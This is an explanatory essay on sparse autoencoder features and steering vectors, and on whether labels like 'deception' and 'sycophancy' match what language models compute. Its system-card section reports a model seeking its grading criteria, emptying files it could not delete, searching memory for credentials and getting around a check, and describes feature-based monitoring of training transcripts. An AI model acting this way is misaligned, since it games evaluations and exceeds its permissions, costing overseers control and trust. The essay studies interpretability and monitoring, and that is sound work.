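# Human-concept labels on sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

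## Directions in a language model and the mental words attached to them

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at its internal workings. Much of the recent work on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, follows roughly the same steps. Researchers find a pattern in the numbers a model computes, check when it appears and what happens when they strengthen it, and give it a short English name. Some names refer to places or things, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Others, such as "deception", "sycophancy" and "refusal", are words people use to describe one another. Developers would like to use these patterns to detect when a model is lying, or to make it stop. Whether that can work depends on what the names describe, and they may not match how the network sorts its inputs.

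### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list, using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and *n* is in the thousands for a large model. A direction is a vector in that space, and activations differ in how far they lie along it.

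The idea that a direction could represent a property comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier networks learned for single words. The vector from "queen" to "king" was nearly the same as the vector from "woman" to "man", so a single vector seemed to represent gender in general. But how well such vectors generalized depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that one set of embeddings scored 75% on one collection of analogy puzzles of this kind and below 30% on a larger one.

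In 2022 Elhage and colleagues stated the linear representation hypothesis in the form most researchers now cite, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. "Feature" here means an underlying feature, a property that the network itself is supposed to represent. The hypothesis is false if it covers all features, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but no counterexample can refute it if it covers only some. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for every such claim, most of which a phrase like "the deception direction" leaves out.

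A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the extra properties along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two properties, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1. The properties can be read back with a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. This fails only when both properties occur at once, because h is then 0 and both read as absent. If each occurs independently in one token out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand tokens, so rare properties can share space with few errors.

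Three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, work in much the same way. When only one property is active, the readings along the other two directions are negative and half its size, and the ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no method of reading can distinguish this from none being active.

In the example with two properties, a reading without the ReLU recovers at most half the variance of either property, however rare they are. Many studies look for a property with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label that the researcher has chosen. Such a probe can therefore score badly on a property that the network holds.

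### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of many overlapping directions, one can try to undo the sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, which it draws from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, decides which entries of the dictionary to use. For an activation h and entry number i it computes

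$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where the vector e_i measures how far h lies along one direction and the number b_i sets a threshold. Below the threshold f_i is zero and the entry stays silent. The decoder then adds up the active entries:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here d_i is the direction that entry i contributes, b is a fixed offset, and F is the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets so as to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

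$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The sum on the right is a penalty on activity that favors solutions in which few entries fire on any given token, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise make it almost zero by making every f_i tiny and every d_i enormous. One entry, with its encoder and its decoder direction, is an SAE feature.

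This loss doesn't measure meaning. It rewards SAE features for helping to rebuild activations with few features active, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether a given one captures an underlying feature, let alone one that people have a word for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call the loss a proxy for interpretability, which is their actual goal. Their study, done at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known application of the method. They trained three SAEs on a middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

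Each SAE feature has two vectors, e_i for reading and d_i for writing, and they need not point the same way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows why with the properties "cat" and "happy". Their directions overlap, but one can still read both without error by using a reading vector for "cat" that is at right angles to the "happy" direction, and one for "happy" that is at right angles to the "cat" direction. A single label on an SAE feature therefore covers both the vector that determines when the feature fires and the vector that determines what it adds, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

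### Steering

The writing vector is the one that matters for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The later layers then use h′ instead of h. The vector v is the steering vector, and the steering coefficient c sets how strongly to add it, or to subtract it if c is negative.

The decoder direction d_i of an SAE feature can serve as a steering vector. Templeton and colleagues used a variant in which they held the feature's activation f_i at a fixed value, which amounts to adding d_i multiplied by the difference between that value and the original f_i. When they held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

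The alternative is to start from a contrast set, which pairs examples that show some behaviour with examples that lack it. The average activation over the first group minus the average over the second gives v. This needs no SAE, but the result depends heavily on the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that such a direction can pick up any other factor that happens to go along with the behaviour in the data. If the dishonest examples are all about money, say, then v is partly a direction for money. Templeton and colleagues built vectors of this sort from the same few examples that had led them to some of their SAE features. They could not make sense of the texts on which those vectors were most active, and in most cases steering with them did not have the expected effect. (They add that this may only be a problem when examples are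 few.)

Both methods rely on the assumption that moving further along the direction means more of the property, which can also be false. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that store the cosine of an angle along a line. Doubling such a value gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number outside the range of possible cosines, rather than a stronger version of the original.

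### Words for states of an agent

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behavior by beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits. For example, we might say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain, or that a man praised a plan because he is a flatterer. The labels "sycophancy", "deception" and "refusal" belong to this practice because they describe agents and what they are trying to do. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" names an object and plays no part in folk psychology, and one can check whether a text refers to the bridge from the text alone.

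A concept such as *Golden Gate Bridge* can be active in a system or not, but David Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait, and that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Conversely, a novelist writing a toady's lines can have the concept in mind without flattering anyone. The label "sycophantic praise", which Templeton and colleagues gave to an SAE feature, fits both the concept and the behavior. Among the texts on which the feature fires most strongly are lines of dialogue in which somebody toasts the Emperor Nero, which suggests a feature for flattery as a subject in text. When Templeton and colleagues held it at five times its maximum activation, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses",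 which suggests a feature for flattering. These two observations don't settle which interpretation is right.

Deception is harder still, because the ordinary word implies a mental state, the intention that someone come to believe something false. A person who passes on a wrong train time in good faith has not deceived anyone. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey, accepts that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and adopts a definition that requires neither. Under that definition, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome connected with its training. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says a detector should pick up deceptive intent. The label "deception" on a feature could be meant in either sense, or the feature could simply fire on stories about liars. Templeton and colleagues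 warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

The label "refusal" presupposes the least, because we can sort replies into those that decline a request and those that comply without assuming anything about what happened inside the model. In ordinary use, though, the word still suggests that someone understood the request and decided against it.

None of this shows that mental words are the wrong ones for describing a language model. Chalmers thinks that some successors to the concepts of belief and desire will be indispensable for explaining AI systems, and he proposes weakening these concepts so that they don't require a mind. In this weaker sense, even a thermostat has a goal (70 degrees) and a representation (it is now 60). I think this is a fair answer to anyone who would ban such words outright.

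It still leaves open which thinned-out state a given direction corresponds to. In his own example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. This is compatible with both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and it doesn't show whether the thought is a goal, a belief or a supposition.

### Three claims behind one label

Someone who calls a direction "deception" may be claiming any of the following.

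- The detection claim: the direction is active when, and only when, deception is present.
- The control claim: changing the direction changes how much the model deceives, and little else.
- The category claim: the network's own computation groups cases in the way the word "deception" does.

Most of the evidence concerns detection and control. Templeton and colleagues tried to show, for their simpler features, that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires and that intervening on the feature has the expected effect. They found it harder to measure whether the feature reliably fires when the concept is present, which detection also requires. They also acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

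A hypothetical case shows how the category claim can fail when the other two hold. A car dealer runs a chatbot. Every conversation begins with the car's data sheet, which the customer cannot see. Occasionally the chatbot writes that a car has had no accidents when the sheet lists one. Researchers find a direction that is active on all of these false replies and on no others. When they subtract it, the chatbot reports the accidents, and its prices, grammar and manners do not change. They label the direction "deception". The detection claim and the control claim are both true on the dealer's conversations.

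Suppose someone traces what the later layers do with this direction and finds that it is active whenever the reply is about to depart from the sheet, and that it switches off copying. It would be just as active if the chatbot corrected a misprint in the sheet or wrote a made-up advertisement at a user's request. It would be inactive if the chatbot misled a customer with a carefully chosen truth ("the last owner never had an accident", when the owner before that did). The direction therefore tracks departures from the sheet, which is a useful category for running a chatbot but isn't the same as deception. No test on the dealer's conversations could reveal the difference, because they happen to contain no misprints, fiction or misleading truths.

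This matters little to the dealer but a great deal to someone who uses the same direction as a lie detector in a model that also writes novels and gives legal advice, because the label is then supposed to hold for inputs that nobody has checked. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and the highest level requires an account that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. The category claim belongs near the top. Successful steering ranks a step below it, even when it works by the mechanism the label implies, and a successful probe ranks much lower on the scale.

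Such mismatches occur even with labels much simpler than "deception". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) searched 36 SAEs for the unit that best covered each letter of the alphabet. The unit roughly matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 cases. In 55%, it fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but the full set of tokens it fired on was 2.7 times as large as the human category. The extra tokens had the letter near the start. For example, the unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers could count this error because everyone agrees on which tokens belong to "b", but nobody has a comparable list for deception.

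How closely a label must fit to be fair depends partly on what it is used for. For "deception", "sycophancy" and "refusal", the question is whether the network's later computation treats the cases people group under the word alike and treats other cases differently. The network may instead group cases along other lines. Lee and colleagues recount that a network trained on the board game Othello gave much clearer readings for "mine" and "yours" than for "black" and "white".

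## How a direction gets its label

An SAE feature initially has a number but no label. The feature that Templeton and colleagues call "sycophantic praise" is number 847,723 in the smallest of their three dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAEs need interpretation, so someone has to look at where a feature fires and write a description. For a steering vector built from a contrast set, the researcher chooses the label first. To find a direction for sycophancy, for instance, they write examples of it and compute the direction from them.

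### From a feature to a description

A large SAE has too many features for anyone to read through, so researchers usually have one language model describe the features of another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) presents an open-source version of this procedure.

Labeling begins with running a large amount of text through the model and recording where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens. The choice of text affected how many features fired at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on their sample, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

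The next step is to show a describing model excerpts on which a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts per feature, with the tokens that activated it marked and the activation strengths listed, and asked for a concise description of what the excerpts had in common. One feature fired on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The model described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. Describing a million features would cost about $200.

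Each excerpt was only 32 tokens long, and the researchers expected to miss features that depend on longer passages. This limit hardly matters for a label like "retreat", but telling flattery from deserved praise usually takes more than two dozen words of context, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knew.

Another language model then tests the description by using it, without seeing the activations, to predict where the feature fires in new excerpts. In detection, the model picks out the excerpts in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones on which the feature fires. Simulation, an older method that takes more compute, has the model predict the feature's strength at every token. These tests catch different mistakes. If a feature fires on the word "to" only in recipes, the description "the word 'to'" will do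 well at fuzzing but worse at detection, because "to" also appears in texts where the feature doesn't fire.

The scores partly agree with human judgment. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection (1 would mean the same ranking). A high score is therefore some evidence that a description fits, but how strong that evidence is depends on the excerpts in the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses 14 excerpts per feature: two on which the feature fires most strongly, two drawn with a preference for strong firings, and ten drawn at random. A rare feature usually does not fire on any of the ten random excerpts. A description that covers only the two strongest cases can then still get 12 of the 14 right (86%), and a judge that always predicts no firing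 would get 10 right (71%).

This remains a common way of labelling features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) has the small model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions and then use them to make predictions. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the same model writes the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up SAE features. Using a better model to write the descriptions may not solve the problem, since Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions did not score much higher than Llama's, and that both were similar to descriptions a human wrote.

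*SAGE* (2025) objects that descriptions written in a single pass often go untested, and instead uses an agent that proposes several explanations and tests them on the SAE. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that a score for a written description measures the feature only indirectly, because the score also depends on how the description was written. A low score could mean that the feature is incoherent or that the description is poor.

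Everyday categories enter this procedure even when no researcher has one in mind, because the describing model learned its vocabulary from human writing and is prompted to be concise. If the network groups its inputs in a way that has no short English name, the best outcome is a clumsy description with a low score, which at least lets readers see that the label fits poorly. It is worse if the describing model picks a familiar word that nearly fits, because the judging model has learned the same associations and may interpret the word just as loosely. Given the label "deception", the judging model will probably pick out stories about liars, so the label can score well on a feature that fires on such stories.

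### When a label fits only the strongest cases

Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times in a sample of text, and a reader notes, for each firing, whether someone in the text is flattering someone else.

| Strength of firing | Number of firings | Flattery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Middling | 1,800 | 1,080 | 60% |
| Weak | 8,000 | 1,600 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,870 | 29% |

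If a describing model is given twenty of the strongest excerpts, about nineteen will contain flattery, so it will reasonably label the feature "flattery". But 71% of the feature's firings are on other kinds of text, perhaps thank-you notes, glowing product reviews and a coach encouraging her team. "Warm words addressed to somebody" might fit the whole range better, but a researcher looking for sycophancy would be less likely to examine a feature with that label.

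Someone using the feature to detect flattery could count only the 200 strongest firings. Of these, 190 would be correct, but that is under 7% of the 2,870 cases of flattery in the table. The table also leaves out any flattery on which the feature doesn't fire, and reading through firings can't reveal those cases.

Templeton and colleagues argue, reasonably, that very weak activations are not especially meaningful and that the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behavior. In the invented example, if the average strength is 10 in the top row, 4 in the middle and 1 at the bottom, flattery makes up 45% of the feature's activity when weighted by strength, rather than 29%. A steeper drop in strength could push that above half, so this argument may justify some labels. Whether it justifies a particular label depends on the whole range of activations, which top-activating examples leave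 out.

Paulo and colleagues observed the same pattern in real features. They tested descriptions of more than 500 features, each on 100 excerpts where the feature fired (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 where it did not. Descriptions written from the strongest examples produced fewer false positives but missed more of the weaker firings, which would not have shown up in a test on the strongest excerpts alone.

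Drawing examples from the whole range of activation strengths can make a description too broad to mean much. One description produced this way covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test. A feature's name can therefore depend on how the examples were sampled, and the same feature might be called "flattery" at one setting and "warm words" at another.

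### How Templeton and colleagues named safety-related features

Templeton and colleagues had millions of features to choose from, so they searched for the ones they wanted by writing a prompt related to a concept and looking at which features fired most strongly. Often they used several prompts and kept the features that fired on all of them but not on a set of contrasting prompts. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. Automatically written labels helped them skim the results.

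The SAE learned its dictionary without any words for mental states, but those words strongly influenced which entries anyone examined. This is a sensible way to find a feature, but a match is weak evidence that the network has a corresponding category, because at least one of a million or more candidates is likely to fit a handful of prompts.

Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in the researchers' longer list of safety-related features, and the researchers wrote some by hand. The descriptions under "Deception and social manipulation" include people fooling or tricking others, and getting close to someone for an ulterior motive. Those under "Power-seeking behavior" include expressions of a desire to seize power, and villainous plots to take over the world. Most of these descriptions say what a text is about, and don't attribute anything to Claude.

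A shorter label can suggest more than a longer one. Templeton and colleagues describe one feature in their list as firing on people who expose their true goals after a triggering event. Elsewhere they call it "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The excerpts they show concern an acquiring company's bait-and-switch, platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate, and a prosecutor who may go back on his word. The longer description fits these excerpts well, but the short name also suggests rebellious AI, which none of them involves.

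Another feature fires on lines in which a speaker claims to have something in common with the listener, such as being an orphan, having braces or drinking. The researchers label it as empathy, or "yeah, me too", and discuss it among the sycophancy features, but it appears in the longer list under deception and social manipulation. The excerpts look like small talk and don't support one heading over the other.

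To test whether a label fits, Templeton and colleagues measured what they call specificity. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on this scale:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the passage.
- 1: the label is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part away from the highlighted text.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or relates to the text near it.
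- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

Templeton and colleagues reported detailed results for four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these because their interpretations were straightforward, and they state that the four are not representative. Strong activations matched the labels very well. The match got worse as activations weakened, with the bridge feature firing faintly on other San Francisco landmarks and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. They suggest that the feature might respond weakly to related ideas, that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activation strength.

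Randomly chosen features also scored as more specific on this scale than neurons from the preceding layer. This supports using SAEs rather than single neurons, but it doesn't show whether any particular deception label is correct.

For the safety-related features, the published evidence is mainly a selection from the twenty texts that activate each feature most strongly, along with examples of steering. Labels tend to look most accurate on these texts. The texts also came from two public collections that contain none of the conversations between users and Claude on which Anthropic had trained the model, even though a label like "sycophantic praise" would be useful for understanding how Claude behaves in conversation.

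The steering results are more impressive. Without steering, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that the saying dated back to at least the 1800s. With the sycophantic-praise feature set to five times its maximum, Claude left out the correction and called the user an unmatched genius. The change was large and fit the label, and nobody had used this conversation to write the label.

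Templeton and colleagues report that steering a feature typically had interesting effects only at strengths outside the range observed in the SAE's training texts, and that the strength needed varied from feature to feature. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires along with several related ones, while steering changes it alone. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically repeats itself or produces other nonsense. The researcher therefore has to find a usable strength in between, and already knows the label when judging the output.

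A case study on deception in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that a successful intervention may reveal little about whether a feature's label is accurate. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although a language model of this type cannot do so. One feature active just before the reply was labeled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Raising a different feature, labeled as representing openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Since features with such different labels can both make the reply truthful, we cannot infer from a truthful reply which label describes what the model was doing before the intervention.

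Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing knowing about lies with lying. That warning applies to the longer list, where the deception labels mostly describe texts about people who deceive. They add that a feature for harmful AI might fire because Claude is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. They claim only that such features could plausibly be useful for safety.

### From a word to a direction

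A steering vector gets its name from the instructions for writing its contrast set. No model describes the direction, and nobody has to check what else it responds to.

Suppose for simplicity that an activation is a sum of properties, each with its own direction u_k, and that s_k(x) is the amount of property k in text x. The difference between the contrast set's two average activations is then

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} = \sum_k \left(\bar s_{k,+} - \bar s_{k,-}\right) u_k$$

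where the plus sign marks the examples with the trait and the minus sign those without it. Every property whose average differs between the groups contributes to v, in proportion to the difference, whether or not the researcher was thinking of it.

Imagine fifty users who each submit a poem, with one gushing and one frank reply to each. The gushing replies score higher on sycophancy by 1.0, but also on warmth by 0.8 and on length by 0.3. The result is

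$$v = 1.0\,u_{\text{sycophancy}} + 0.8\,u_{\text{warmth}} + 0.3\,u_{\text{length}}$$

A thousand more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise without moving it towards zero. The researcher also sees only the sum of the three terms. The network may have no direction for sycophancy, and may instead represent the gushing replies as warm, long and in agreement with the user. The procedure would still return a vector, which the researcher would call "sycophancy", and adding it to the activations might well make the model's replies gushing.

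The usual remedy is to write examples that separate warmth from sycophancy, such as warm replies that are frank and cool ones that flatter. This can remove warmth from v, but it works only for properties that somebody thought to balance, and some can hardly be balanced. For example, it is difficult to write a sycophantic reply that doesn't please the user in some way, so with almost any contrast set for sycophancy, v will include a direction for pleasing the user.

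Templeton and colleagues compared vectors built from a few examples with the matching SAE features on seven concepts. Some vectors also used negative examples meant to control for other differences. The vectors steered about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but only the features steered usefully for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers had picked these seven concepts because steering with the features had worked, so the comparison favours features.

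### The wording in system cards

Developers now use these labels in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports that the company's evaluations included tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic calls SAE features and related methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". A passage from that card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the commentator thezvi, refers to "evaluation awareness representations". When Anthropic inhibited these, some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly. The company adds that the model may simply consider whether it is being tested as part of recognizing attempts at misuse.

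The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, goes further in using such names to describe what a model is doing. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria by which it would be graded. In another task, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this. Anthropic then describes the model as ignoring an implied restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong", treating the label as a statement about what the model thinks of its own action. To support the label, the card presents top-activating examples and the words that the feature makes more likely.

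Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic is more cautious. In one episode the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials, and the company finds no clear evidence that the model knew this was wrong. Of another episode, it writes that features for secrecy and policy violation indicate that the model is getting around a check, but not that it thinks doing so is wrong. A forum post, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, calls its own labels "qualitative shorthand". One of them is "Appreciative Deflection", for a feature whose strongest examples often open with praise and then change the subject without disclosing anything.

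The Mythos labels combine both ways of naming a direction. Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and distress. An automated pipeline then wrote pairs of contrasting examples for each concept, which were used to select the SAE features. The card's emotion vectors come from stories about characters who feel the emotion, and its persona vectors come from models told to act out a personality. A frustration vector therefore starts as a direction for frustrated people in fiction, and separate evidence is needed to show whether it means the same thing when the model is fixing code.

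To find worrying episodes, Anthropic sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature fired more strongly than on about 99% of a comparison set. It then had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the groups in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a story that involved it. This filter makes the monitoring more useful, but it also means that the published episodes were selected by context as well as by feature activation. Feature activation alone was not enough to distinguish a model that was manipulating someone from one that was reading about manipulation.

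## Features that respond to unrelated things

Before researchers turned to SAEs, many tried to label neurons. A neuron is a single number in a layer where the network applies a function such as the ReLU to each number separately. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things people regard as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

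### Why neurons mix meanings

Superposition predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things. If a network stores more properties than it has neurons, and each property activates at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to more than one property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five properties of differing importance in two numbers. When the properties occurred often, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own number. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. At any rotation of the pentagon about its center, at least two corners have positive values on each axis, so both numbers respond to more than one property.

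If superposition were the only cause, one could design a network without it and get clean neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave up, for a reason they illustrate with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own next word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two:

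$$L_{A} = \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\qquad L_{AB} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training favors the mixed neuron because it lowers the loss, even though nothing here overlaps. The researchers therefore left the network unchanged and trained SAEs on it afterwards, hoping for units that each had one meaning.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer network with 512 neurons, focusing on an SAE with 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues conceded that their features were probably not completely monosemantic and that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

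One proposed explanation for weak firings on unrelated things is that a feature might point at a slight angle to the intended direction. Suppose its reading vector is off by 20°, towards an unrelated property at right angles to the intended one. The intended property then gives a reading of cos 20° ≈ 0.94, and the unrelated one gives sin 20° ≈ 0.34, which looks like a weak firing on something irrelevant. Templeton and colleagues found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstructed activations much worse. This suggests that at least some of the weak firings are removable noise from the SAE. Strong firings on unrelated things would be more serious, and later work on an open model found some.

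### The coffee feature and the coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. They used a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer, with 32,768 features each. Another language model, o4-mini, generated the labels.

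The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on test sentences more closely related to coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering and with coffee at a steering coefficient of 2. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels, both in the text they fired on and in their effect on the output.

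Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee" but fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers subtracted it, at a coefficient of −20, the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled as the word "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Adding it made the model name Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa, but also fill an account of somebody's day with the word "morning". A third feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires strongly on a photographer's exposure settings.

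Steering can make a wrong label look right. When the researchers added the "coff" feature at a coefficient of 10, the margarita became coffee, which fits the label. The funeral prompt reveals the mistake, but few people would think to try it unless they already knew the feature fires on coffins. Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus less on what features represent and more on how changing them affects the output, much as drug trials measure outcomes in patients. Their example shows that this helps only if the prompts are varied enough.

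The researchers also found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, five of them in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguished these five, they wrote ten terms to fit each label, such as "latte art" for café culture and "espresso diplomacy" for cultural significance. They then rescaled the features' activations and summed them over each list.

| Label for which the terms were written | Score of that feature | Highest score | Feature with the highest score |
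|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 | Coffee-related experiences |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 | The same |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 | Cafés and coffee culture |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 | The same |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 | Coffee and related terms |

The intended feature ranked first for only two of the five lists. The test is small, and phrases like "caffeine capitalism" are rare in ordinary text. It was also unfair to the drinks feature, which fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank" and does not fire on the word "coffee" alone. The five features may well have different functions, but someone choosing among them to build a coffee detector could not rely on the labels.

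The effect of steering depended on the layer, the strength and the prompt. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee". At a coefficient of 5, the one in layer 6 reduced the output to repetitions of "coffee", the one in layer 19 produced a normal paragraph about coffee, and the one in layer 29 did not replace the margarita. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. When the researchers asked for an example of a bird, a feature labeled as being about pigeons and airborne topics changed the answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength they report. Whether a feature fires can also depend on context. Another coffee feature fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

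Some labels were wrong because their features fire on tokens unrelated to the labeled concept. A feature labeled as discussions of climate change fires on almost 97% of all tokens. Perhaps it helps reconstruct something that nearly every activation contains, and the excerpts given to the labeling model happened to be about the climate. Another feature, labeled as weight loss and body shaping, fires most strongly on the marker that opens every text.

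Ronge and colleagues state that their examples are not representative, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. Some of the failures may be caused by o4-mini rather than the SAEs. The researchers argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find, which seems right for a lie detector.

### Three explanations for a feature that looks mixed

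Whether a feature counts as polysemantic depends on the categories one compares it with. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an ideal monosemantic feature as one that fires only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) links each feature to one concept from a predefined set of non-overlapping concepts, and notes that it is unclear whether monosemanticity has a ground truth. The "coff" feature mixes hot drinks and funerals if the categories are topics, but has one meaning if they are letter sequences.

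Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features and "cat + car" as a mixture, but they admit that features are hard to define satisfactorily. They are reluctant to define them as concepts that humans understand. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described yet, and that structure should still count as a feature.

A feature that seems to respond to unrelated things could be a real mixture, an artifact of the SAE, or a single category that people have no word for.

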